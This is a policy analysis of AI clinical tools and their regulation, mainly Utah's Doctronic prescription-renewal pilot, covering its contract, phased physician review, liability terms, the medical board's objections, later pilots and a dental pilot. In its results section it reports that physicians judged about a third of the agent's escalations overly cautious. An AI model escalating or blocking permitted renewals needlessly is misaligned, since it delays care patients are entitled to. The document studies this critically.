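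The company's lawyers, from the Institute for Justice, argued that the law only protected optometrists from competition and so violated the state constitution. In KevinMD's *Online eye exams spark legal battle over health care access* (2025), they say a South Carolina doctor can prescribe almost anything through telemedicine except lenses. On the other side, an optometrist and a neuro-ophthalmologist testified in writing that people who skip examinations may have undetected glaucoma or diabetes, and that a badly fitting contact lens can scar the eye before the patient notices symptoms.

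In January 2026 all five justices upheld the law. They applied the most lenient constitutional test, under which the challenger must disprove every conceivable justification. The court acknowledged that parts of the two experts' statements supported the opposite conclusion. Its ruling means that legislators could reasonably have believed the law protected health, but the court did not have to decide whether it does.

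In 2016, South Carolina's legislators had no federal finding that the test worked. The FDA had not cleared it, and in 2017 the agency warned Opternative about selling it without clearance. The Institute for Justice (2026) now describes Visibly as the country's first FDA-cleared online vision test. Clearance did not help it in South Carolina, because states regulate prescribing.

### Clinical risk or lost income?

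The harm from a wrong answer does not seem to explain why IDx-DR met less resistance. A missed case of retinopathy can end in blindness, while a wrong prescription for glasses usually means headaches and another pair of glasses. Contact lenses are riskier than glasses, but South Carolina's law covers both.

The optometrists' better argument concerns the diseases that nobody looks for, but IDx-DR has the same gap. In its trial, the software gave a negative result to 6 of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and to 13 of the 26 with signs that can point to macular degeneration. It was not built to find either disease, and its label carries a warning that it does not screen for glaucoma, but a patient could still go home believing that their eyes were fine.

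The two tests do differ clinically, though. IDx-DR mostly reaches people who would otherwise not have been tested, while the online test lets people skip an examination they would otherwise have needed to get new glasses. Some of those examinations would have found a disease. But each one also earns an optometrist a fee, and often a sale of glasses, so this argument is just as consistent with the income explanation.

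The positions of the two eye professions help to separate the explanations. According to the court, the American Academy of Ophthalmology's own policy is that an in-person examination is not always medically necessary before a doctor prescribes lenses. Ophthalmologists, who also treat disease and operate, depend less on routine eye tests than optometrists do. If both professions were judging only the risk to patients, it would be odd for ophthalmologists to be less worried, since they have more training in eye disease. But the South Carolina Medical Association supported the law even though most of its members had no eye-test business to lose.

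Lost income therefore seems to better explain why optometrists fought so hard and why the law went as far as it did. Legislators worried about hidden disease could have allowed online renewals for a year or two after a full examination. Clinical risk explains more of the response to IDx-DR, whose makers had a trial and a safe route for patients who tested positive. But specialists also stood to lose little income from it, and that could change.

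Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes. Half already see an eye specialist every year, and the clinic screens the other 500 with the software. If about a fifth of those screened have the eye disease, as in the part of the trial without extra high-risk patients, the software will refer roughly 140, including those with unreadable pictures. If half of those referred go, specialists gain 70 visits. But if 100 of the regular attenders switch to the software, only about 27 of them will still need a specialist, so specialists lose 73 visits. They would then see slightly fewer patients than before, although those patients would need more treatment. In 2023 American clinics billed for about 59 AI screenings per 100,000 patients with diabetes, too few to show how specialists would react to losing visits.

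## Utah's prescription renewal pilot: who reviews what

A patient who tests positive with IDx-DR still sees a specialist before anyone treats them. In the later phases of Utah's pilot, by contrast, Doctronic's agent may approve a prescription renewal and send it straight to the pharmacy, so a patient could be taking the pills before any physician looks at the case. The contract that allows this dates from October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026. News reports conflict on how much of the agent's work physicians must review, and give little explanation of what a physician's name on the prescription means. The contract's text mostly resolves both questions.

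### A contract that suspends the rules

A regulatory mitigation agreement is a Utah contract that suspends named rules for one AI product for a limited time. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the Department of Commerce in 2024 and gave it the power to negotiate these contracts. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces a suspended rule must also sign. For clinical work, that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The contract cannot change the rule for everyone else. Its main aim is to gather evidence about whether the rule needs changing.

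The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now sets out eight steps for applicants, including a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, a review by outside experts and a demonstration version that officials try to break. Doctronic's product was the first clinical one the office authorised, and the company's published proposal is ten pages long. That proposal is part of the contract, so Doctronic drafted most of the safety procedures that bind it, and the state approved them.

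The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the division and Doctronic all signed the 12-month *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, despite the word "draft" in its heading. Schedule A lists the rules that the division will not enforce, Schedule B is Doctronic's proposal, and Schedule C lists 192 drugs. Federal law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue. The office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The division does not have that right, but its promise not to enforce the rules applies only while Doctronic complies with the terms.

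### One renewal from start to finish

Suppose the woman who takes lisinopril has no refills left and asks Doctronic for a renewal. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes the first steps. She confirms she is in Utah, enters the drug, chooses a pharmacy in the state, uploads her ID and a selfie, and pays $4. Doctronic must tell her she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data, and how to complain to the state.

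Under Schedule B, the patient then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the agent reads her name, the drug and the dose from the picture. The agent also queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records from pharmacies. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it must escalate the case to a human clinician.

If the records match, the agent takes a history. It asks how she takes the drug and for what condition, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new symptoms or new illnesses. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, and any blood tests she should have had, which for lisinopril would include a kidney function test. Most of this information can come only from her. If she has started taking over-the-counter ibuprofen for her knee, the agent won't know unless she mentions it. A clinician working from a phone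 message would have the same problem, though her regular doctor might remember that she has knee trouble.

The agent then applies clinical guidelines and, if the case fits them, approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It escalates to a physician if the case is complicated, the information conflicts or the drug may be causing harm. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. The agent may not change her dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, she must see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

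The pharmacist can see that the order came from an AI system and may refer it to a Doctronic physician. The doctor who first prescribed the lisinopril gets no alert. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic relies on patients to tell their doctors, but sends the renewal to Surescripts, where the doctor's record system can find it. Doctronic must log every decision the agent makes, but Schedule A exempts the agent from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

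### How many cases physicians must review

Schedule B divides the pilot into three phases. In Phase 1, physicians check every decision before it takes effect (prior review). In Phase 2, they check every decision afterwards (retrospective review). In Phase 3, they check only a sample of decisions afterwards (sampled review).

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medicines now moves from Phase 1 to Phase 2 separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. Reports disagree about the size of Phase 1. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, and Healthesystems both give it as the first 250 patients overall, while Fortune (2026) reported 250 renewals in each category of medication. The contract as originally signed supports the first figure,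 because Schedule B refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", but the parties have since amended it.

The amendment raises Phase 1 from 250 prescriptions to at least 2,250, if its groups are the nine drug classes in Schedule C. Under the original count, blood thinners such as rivaroxaban could have moved to Phase 2 after physicians had reviewed only a handful of their renewals, because blood pressure pills would have made up most of the 250. Now blood thinners must reach 250 by themselves. The same problem could still arise within a group. For example, lisinopril and atorvastatin could make up most of the cardiovascular reviews, so a much less common heart failure drug could move to Phase 2 after very few of its own.

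Accounts of Phase 2 also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check on 10% of cases. Under Schedule B, physicians must review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and the office's list of amendments does not include a reduction. A 10% sample would cover about 100 of those patients.

Schedule B is much vaguer about what counts as success. It names benchmarks for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent and how often pharmacists ask for a physician, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Another benchmark, the share of requests the agent approves, is a poor measure of safety unless someone knows how many it should have approved.

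Utah has asked for more from later companies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published the terms for Legion Health, whose agent renews some mental health medicines. The office's FAQ gives general terms for the newer "care pathway" pilots, in which an agent may start a treatment as well as continue one.

| | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health | Care pathway pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
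| Prior review | First 250 patients; no pass mark | First 250 requests; over 98% agreement | Two independent physicians approve every prescription; at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops |
| Retrospective review | Next 1,000 patients; no pass mark | Next 1,000 requests; over 99% agreement | Weekly physician reviews |
| Sampled review | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month | At least 10% each month |

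Schedule B sets no pass marks, so the office must use its own judgement to decide about Phase 2. This is not necessarily lenient, since the office could refuse to advance an agent with excellent figures. But outsiders cannot tell from the schedule whether Doctronic has performed well enough to advance.

### The named prescriber

Schedule A lets the agent itself authorise a renewal, and the division agrees not to treat this as unlicensed practice. Under a separate clause, the division will not discipline someone who relies on the agent "solely by being the named prescriber for such renewals". The named prescriber is the licensed person whose name appears on the prescription, whether or not they made the decision. To qualify for this protection, that person must work for Doctronic as an employee or contractor and must not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider.

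The clause covers Utah's general rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, along with the conduct rules for seven groups of professionals:

- nurses, including nurse practitioners
- mental health professionals, such as clinical social workers and counsellors
- psychologists
- physicians
- osteopathic physicians, who hold a different medical degree but have the same authority to prescribe
- physician assistants
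- naturopathic physicians

Two of the citations mistakenly refer to Title 59, Utah's tax code, but their links lead to the rules for physicians and physician assistants. The list also looks broader than necessary, since social workers and counsellors cannot prescribe lisinopril. The drafters may have wanted to cover anyone Doctronic might employ. Even so, Schedule A would have let a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant put their name on a renewal, while Schedule B allows only physicians to review renewals. The office now says that every renewal carries a physician's name.

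Pharmacists are not on the list. The pharmacist who dispenses the lisinopril usually works for someone else and remains subject to the ordinary conduct rules. In Phases 2 and 3, the pharmacist may be the only licensed person who sees a renewal before the patient takes the drug.

A prescriber's signature normally shows that a licensed person has approved the treatment and can lose their licence if the decision was reckless. This is still true in Phase 1, because a physician who reviews and approves a request does more than supply a name, so on a plain reading the waiver does not protect them. From Phase 2 onwards, the same physician's name could appear on a prescription for a request they never saw, and the division has agreed not to discipline them for it.

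The ban on contact with patients makes sense up to a point, because a physician who takes part in someone's care should be responsible for it in the usual way. But the ban also gives the named prescriber a reason not to get involved. Suppose the physician notices the lisinopril renewal and phones the patient to ask about painkillers. The physician could lose the waiver's protection for making that call, even though it could prevent kidney damage.

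The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, however, maintains in its FAQ that a physician signs and approves every refill, either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI, and that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". This position has some merit. Physicians already sign standing orders that let nurses vaccinate people the physician never meets, and they answer for the content of those orders. The waiver might not protect a physician who wrote a dangerous rule for the agent, because writing rules goes beyond being the named prescriber. But Schedule B does not identify anyone who is responsible for the rules, and the division has promised not to enforce the licensing standards against someone who is only the named prescriber.

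A patient could still sue the physician or Doctronic, which told Fortune that it has malpractice insurance covering the AI. The outcome would be uncertain. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors that injure patients. A lawsuit also comes after an injury, whereas a licensing division can act on a pattern of careless approvals before anyone gets hurt.

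### Reviewers who work for the company

Doctronic's own physicians carry out the reviews in all three phases and also receive the cases that the agent escalates or that pharmacists question. The company and the state office therefore hold most of the power over the agent, and no independent clinician can approve or refuse a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
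| Setting the agent's rules | Doctronic proposes them; the office and the division approve them |
| Approving a renewal | Doctronic's physicians in Phase 1; the agent afterwards, unless it escalates |
| Questioning a renewal | The pharmacist or the patient, who can ask for a Doctronic physician |
| Auditing decisions | Doctronic's physicians, the office and outside evaluators |
| Ending the pilot | The office or Doctronic |

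The office's leaders are not clinicians either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists physicians, a pharmacist, a physician assistant and Mello on a group that advises the office. The contract gives these advisers no power to stop the agent.

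The pilot strengthens the usual incentive for a reviewer on the company's payroll to approve, because Doctronic wants to reach Phase 2 and must report the agreement rate to the state every month. Doctronic also has a financial reason to want fewer escalations. The office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but that is hard to reconcile with the prices. A patient pays $4 for a renewal but, as in every pilot, can ask for a free telehealth consultation with a physician, and Doctronic's proposal prices its ordinary video visits at $39. Each consultation the agent avoids saves the company a physician's time.

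Doctronic's physicians know the system and can correct it quickly, which is a reason to keep them as reviewers. But someone else should check a sample of their reviews, including ones where they agreed with the agent.

### The first five months

Utah published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

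| The agent's decision | The physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Thought it overly cautious | 87 |

In the 65 disagreements, according to TechTarget, the physicians wanted more information first, such as laboratory results to confirm what the patient had said. They had not found that the drug was wrong for the patient. A second physician reviewed these cases and thought the extra information was unnecessary in most of them. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of the cases in which the agent had recommended it. Neither physician approved the remaining cases, about 22 of the 720.

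The 97% figure is biased in the agent's favor, because only the disagreements got a second opinion, which could raise the agent's score but not lower it. A second physician might also have had concerns about some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. More usefully, the state's slides report that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. To measure that properly, pairs of physicians would have to judge the same mixture of cases without seeing each other's answers. The office now expects companies to publish their disagreement rate alongside a measured rate of disagreement between humans.

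Even 97% would fall short of the 98% that Utah requires of Legion Health, although the two companies may not count agreement in the same way. It is also lower than the 99.2% agreement with human clinicians that Doctronic was advertising when the pilot began. That figure came from a study, co-written by both of Doctronic's founders, that measured how often treatment plans matched in 500 urgent care visits and did not test renewals.

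Physicians made these judgements from the information the agent had collected, so they could notice when it had failed to ask a question but could not easily tell when a patient had given a wrong answer. If the woman on lisinopril said that her kidney test was fine when she had never had one, a physician reading the conversation might approve the renewal too, and the case would count as agreement. The requests for laboratory results suggest that some reviewers saw the problem. On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The slides later listed improved requirements for records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

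The count of 65 disputed renewals does not measure how much harm they could have done. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the disagreements reported so far between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk", based on analysis supplied by Doctronic. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, which is reassuring but not surprising while a physician was approving every prescription. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office had no robust evidence yet that the pilot benefited patients, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

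The state office welcomed the agent's cautious escalations and was in no hurry to reduce them, but Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Tuning would complicate the count towards Phase 2. If Doctronic loosened the agent's rules after 200 prescriptions in a group, only the last 50 reviews would apply to the version that entered Phase 2.

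### Changes since the first results

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot to be suspended. The parties have since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills. The state has also revised the liability terms and started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, but no results appear to be public yet.

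Utah has expanded the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new pilots in October. They cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). Evaluators from outside the office will now vet each new proposal.

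Doctronic's progress has been slower than the company expected. In July it told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it would soon move to fully automated renewals, but the pilot was still in Phase 1 seven months after its launch. The original 12-month term ended in late October, but patients could still use the service in November, which implies that the state extended the contract. By early December, neither the state nor Doctronic appeared to have announced that any group of medicines had reached Phase 2. If none has, a physician has approved every renewal beforehand, and no one has needed the protection of the named prescriber clause.

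## The Utah medical board's objection and what followed

Utah's medical licensing board learned about Doctronic's pilot only after patients could use it. The board has nine physicians, three physician assistants and two members of the public. On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately, and the state refused the next day. The state later changed some of the pilot's terms and let the board comment on new proposals, but the board still cannot stop a pilot.

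### The letter and the reply

The argument had started a month earlier, when Zach Boyd, director of the state's AI office, attended the board's March meeting. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, several members thought Doctronic was in effect practising medicine without a licence, and some objected to particular drugs on its list. Boyd told them that individual physicians could not opt out, because the choice belonged to the patient. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, said he was afraid "that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths".

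In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on a poor treatment for months or years. The board also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety. Eight of the nine physicians and all three physician assistants signed the letter, but the ninth physician and both public members did not.

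Boyd and Mark Steinagel, who directs the Division of Professional Licensing, replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was approving every renewal. They denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome, described the board's role as advisory, and added in a footnote that the board could issue such a letter only from a public meeting. KUER pointed out that the reply left out the reviewers' overall conclusions.

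The board addressed the footnote on 21 May by unanimously ratifying the letter in an open meeting, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Both public members explained that day why they had not signed, but the minutes do not record their reasons.

### Process, authority and safety

The letter mixed complaints about process, authority and safety, and they are not equally strong.

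The board had a fair complaint about the process, though apparently not a legal one. Utah law directs the AI office to consult the relevant agencies about an agreement. The licensing division had signed this one, and the department told KUER that the law did not require anyone to consult the board. But the division normally regulates physicians in collaboration with the board, and this time it had agreed, without asking the board first, not to enforce some of the conduct rules for physicians. Smith, speaking for himself in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), said the state had essentially told members they had no say.

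The board's claim about authority is weaker. The board wrote that overseeing refills is "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners", and a few sentences later that refills "require physician authorization". The second claim is narrower and does not match Utah practice. Nurse practitioners there renew prescriptions without a physician, pharmacists can give limited emergency refills, and three of the letter's signers were physician assistants. The first claim is accurate, which is why Doctronic needed a waiver. But the legislature had given the AI office the power to suspend such rules to find out whether they are still needed, so citing the rule does not show that it should stay.

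The letter's comments on safety did not name a drug or describe a case of harm. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had been more specific in public, raising concerns about a heart-rhythm drug, blood thinners, steroids, diuretics and the agent's limited access to patients' medical records.

These concerns did not make a strong case for *immediate* suspension, because a physician was approving each renewal, much as the board wanted. They were a stronger argument against the later phases, in which the agent could send a renewal to the pharmacy before any physician saw it. The state replied only that Doctronic would first have to demonstrate consistent safety, and the contract set no threshold for that.

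### What the office conceded in May

Fifteen days after refusing to suspend the pilot, the AI office published a memorandum that accepted a good deal of the safety case.

Suppose the woman who takes lisinopril had a poor result on a kidney test at her clinic in March. Surescripts, the pharmacy network that Doctronic checks, would show that she had collected her pills, but would not reliably show the test, a new diagnosis or a doctor's note telling her to stop. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged that such information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic's agent renews. It also conceded that comparisons with emergency departments and pharmacists, who often work without full records but can at least see or talk to the patient, were "not a complete defense" of the pilot.

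The office considered three options:

- **A hard requirement.** The agent could renew the lisinopril only if Doctronic retrieved the woman's health record or she agreed to a free telehealth appointment with one of its clinicians.
- **Encouragement.** Doctronic would recommend record retrieval or the free appointment on her first or second visit. If she refused, it would record why and could still renew the drug.
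- **No change.**

It chose encouragement because a hard requirement would add little safety, several existing services renew prescriptions with about as little information, and the pilot's data would probably be worth more than the remaining risk.

The office had two reasons for thinking a hard requirement would add little safety. First, a physician still reviewed every renewal, though that will no longer be true once a group of medicines leaves Phase 1. Second, Doctronic's list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the same memorandum, the office proposed requiring current laboratory results for patients on blood thinners and a blood test for those on the diuretic chlorthalidone, so the list evidently did include drugs for which test results matter.

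The comparison with existing services relied partly on telehealth companies, which often refill prescriptions without a patient's earlier records, and on clinics where a covering clinician approves refills with little individual review. Ordinary practice may well be that lax, but that is not evidence that the agent is safe. The argument about data is better, because nobody yet knows how safe these renewals are for ordinary patients. However, the pilot would also have produced data under a hard requirement, from fewer patients.

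The office also worried that a hard requirement could keep out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. But the requirement would have excluded only those who turned down the free appointment. Some might well have done so, since avoiding an appointment is much of the service's appeal, but the office did not estimate how many. It also cited an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. This is a reason to make renewals easier, but a faster renewal helps only those who would otherwise run out, and people also skip medicines for other reasons, including cost and side effects.

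The office largely agreed with the critics about individual drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, the heart-rhythm drug, and any others in its class. Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, the agent would ask about signs of bleeding, neurological symptoms, new painkillers and planned procedures, and would refer the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any of these. Patients on these drugs would also see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year.

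The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Someone who had paid $4 for a renewal and then had a serious bleed could recover at most $200. The office wanted the disclaimer deleted and the cap lifted for claims about renewals.

### Which proposals took effect

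The state's later accounts confirm some of these changes and leave others unclear. The table draws on the FAQ from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's slides for the board.

| Subject | Proposal on 6 May | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it and similar drugs | The state removed flecainide, and also butalbital, which the memorandum had not mentioned |
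| Drugs that reduce clotting | Screening questions, physician visits and current laboratory results | The slides mention only a "clarification of process on certain drugs" |
| Steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; regular physician visits for long-term prednisone | As above |
| Chlorthalidone | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days | As above |
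| Health records | Encourage retrieval or a free appointment | The slides list improved requirements but do not describe them |
| Liability | Delete the malpractice disclaimer and lift the damages cap | The slides list updated terms; the FAQ says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm |

The FAQ's list of changes to Doctronic's contract does not include the rules for blood thinners. The state may have put them in a separate protocol, since the memorandum called only for documentation that Doctronic had adopted them. If so, the state should say so, because these were probably the most important proposals. A patient on rivaroxaban who starts taking ibuprofen can bleed seriously, and asking about new painkillers before each refill is an easy way to catch the combination.

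Specialists had already reviewed the plan, as the state claimed, and their advice led the state to remove several riskier drugs before launch. But flecainide stayed on the list until board members complained about it. One drug out of nearly 200 does not show that the review was careless, though it suggests that the state would have benefited from consulting the board earlier.

### Support from outside the board

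In June, the board received a letter from the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, including 1,827 in Utah. The College urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe, effective and fair. The board had no vote on the matter, but the College also sent copies to the governor and to Boyd.

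The College's most useful argument was that evaluators should measure more than how often Doctronic's agent and its reviewing physicians agree on a renewal, since they may both be wrong. It wanted evaluators to count the important problems the agent misses and the refills it wrongly refuses, and to check whether the agent does worse for disadvantaged patients. A state could do all of this without deciding which profession should supervise the agent.

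Its warning about automation bias is harder to fit with its conclusion. If physicians trust software too much, their approval of each renewal is a weaker safeguard than it looks. That may be a reason to test the reviewers or limit their caseloads, but it does not by itself support keeping physician review as it is. The College also asked for "appropriate physician oversight" even after the evidence has been gathered, without explaining why the overseer must be a physician.

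Internists could lose renewal work, so their opposition could be partly territorial. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has no such stake but reached a similar conclusion. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), sent in May, supported the board's call for suspension. In July, eleven organisations signed Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), which called for medical boards elsewhere to oppose AI renewals pending further review. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor who also has a medical degree, told KUER that the state should suspend and redesign the pilot. He worried that poor methods would produce unusable data.

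### Who had the expertise and who had the power

Critics have stressed that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme is a doctor, but the office does have medical advisers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* lists 21 members, including 12 physicians, a pharmacist, a physician assistant and a registered nurse. The members review proposals and suggest safeguards, but the office "makes every decision" about whether a pilot goes ahead.

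Physicians therefore had plenty of influence over the pilot but little independent control. Doctronic's own physicians could refuse a renewal, while the outside physicians on the advisory network and the medical board could only give advice. Only Boyd's office and Doctronic could end the pilot. The licensing division could block it at the start by refusing to sign an agreement, a power the board never had.

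This division of power may be reasonable, because a board made up mostly of physicians and physician assistants has an interest in the outcome and could use a veto to block a safe competitor. But someone with clinical knowledge and no stake in the company should at least be able to pause renewals of a particular drug. With that power, a reviewer worried about flecainide could have stopped its renewal without shutting down the whole pilot.

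### The later pilots

Utah has since authorised other agents, often under stricter terms. Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric medicines, such as antidepressants, and August AI's agent renews existing prescriptions. Nolla Health's agent diagnoses milder acne in adults and starts treatment with creams or gels. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla's three stages of review and its starting price of $4.99 a month.

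| Agent | Review before the prescription takes effect | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Legion | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement, then a random monthly sample |
| August | Every refill until the agent meets the benchmarks in its agreement | The agent may then send refills directly to the pharmacy |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Every decision up to the 500th patient, then a sample |

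To pass, Legion's agent must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. An agent with a long-run agreement rate of 97% would have only about a one in eight chance of passing. But the test's strictness also depends on the reviewers, since a physician who approves almost everything could let even a poor agent pass.

Nolla's agent also falls under the office's general rule that two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. Unlike Doctronic's review, this gives the state two opinions on every case, so it can properly measure how often physicians disagree. The rule does not make clear whether "independent" means independent of the company or only of each other.

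The length of Nolla's first stage is also uncertain. According to Bruce, it ends after 100 patients, but according to the office's FAQ, it requires at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" across "hundreds of cases". A hard stop is a rule that the agent may never override, such as the one against treating a pregnant patient. If the agent missed a hard stop in one of every 100 cases, it would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without missing any, but only a 5% chance of getting through 300, so the office's version would be a much better test.

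The terms also do not fully match the risks. Doctronic's agent can renew blood thinners, yet its original contract set no pass mark, while Nolla's agent prescribes acne creams under a detailed one. The difference makes some sense because starting a treatment requires a diagnosis and continuing one usually doesn't. Nolla's contract also came later, after months of criticism. Even so, the office now has a better model for review than the one it accepted from Doctronic, and patients on blood thinners need it more than patients using acne creams do.

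In all these pilots the reviewers are physicians. A nurse practitioner in Utah can prescribe tretinoin cream for acne on her own authority, but under the office's terms she could not be one of the two people who check the same prescription from Nolla's agent. The state has not explained this restriction. It may have wanted to avoid another dispute with the medical board.

### The board's new role and the health systems

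In its April reply, the state had invited the board to look at the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists. The board held a special meeting on AI on 18 June to decide how to respond. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), James Sutton, a physician assistant, complained that the state had begun by asking how to introduce AI instead of whether to. Grant Madsen, one of the public members who had not signed the letter, thought there was a great framework for moving forward. Smith asked whether the board even had the authority to propose a working group.

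State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a set of slides for a meeting, proposed that a group review each agent's scope and the evidence on its competence and oversight, then make recommendations to the medical board. The AI office now says that the group meets with it regularly and sees proposals before approval, and it counts this review as part of its vetting of Nolla. The state had also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, which is a lot of work for members who mostly have other jobs.

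So the board now has some influence over the rules for new agents and has been invited to examine the results of existing ones. It has no part in approving individual prescriptions and cannot suspend an agent. If the working group found a dangerous drug on a company's list, it could warn the office directly, but the office could still decline to act.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported in October that two Utah health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, had also joined. They will most likely evaluate the agents, since the office says that academic health organisations and technical auditors will review de-identified records of the agents' decisions and test the safeguards. Staff from the two systems and the university's medical school already fill eight of the 21 places on the advisory network. They have clinical knowledge that the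 office's own staff lack, and they don't work for the companies. But health systems employ clinicians whose work the agents could replace, and they might also want to buy the agents to save money. These interests conflict, and it is hard to predict which would be stronger.

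## Dental hygienists and pharmacists: wider scope or bypassed

Physicians do all the reviewing in Utah's prescribing pilots. An earlier Utah pilot, in dentistry, lets dental hygienists make some diagnoses that the law otherwise leaves to dentists, provided that an AI reading of the X-ray matches theirs. Pharmacists have sought wider authority over prescription renewals for years, but the state gave that work to software instead.

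### The Dentacor pilot

Dentacor is a Utah company that sends hygienists to shelters, recovery programmes and transitional housing, where many people have had untreated dental disease for years. According to Government Technology, Dentacor's regulatory mitigation agreement, the contract that relaxes the rules for its AI tool, dates from May 2025. That was five months before Doctronic's agreement for prescription refills, although the state's AI office describes refills as the first clinical use it authorised.

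According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Dentacor*, a hygienist may diagnose specific conditions if the AI confirms the diagnosis, and any disagreement goes to a licensed dentist. The 12-month agreement allows only a limited set of procedures. Patients must give informed consent, and Dentacor must report to the state every month. The office's public summary does not list the conditions or procedures, though the risk depends heavily on them. For example, a hygienist who misses an abscess could do much more harm than one who wrongly diagnoses early decay and applies fluoride.

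In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026), Boyd, the office's director, hypothesized that AI X-ray tools are now good enough for hygienists to take over some diagnosis and treatment planning from dentists.

Under the Utah Code's *Practice Standards*, a hygienist ordinarily follows a dentist's treatment plan. Hygienists in public health settings can already do much of their work unsupervised, apart from tasks such as X-rays, but diagnosis is still part of dentistry. Dentacor therefore probably needed relief more from the rules on diagnosis and treatment plans than from the rules on cleaning teeth.

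The law also lets a dentist work with a hygienist by teledentistry, so a dentist could already study an X-ray sent from a shelter without travelling there. The pilot saves the time the dentist would spend studying it. The number of extra patients Dentacor can treat as a result depends on how hard it is to find dentists who will read X-rays remotely for low-income patients.

Utah was already widening hygienists' scope in other ways. The 2025 amendments required the licensing division to create certificates for tasks such as placing fillings and injecting botulinum toxin, with a dentist in the building. Dentacor's pilot instead expands the decisions hygienists may make. In Abbott's theory, diagnosis is closer to the core of a profession's work than manual tasks are, so dentists might guard it more closely.

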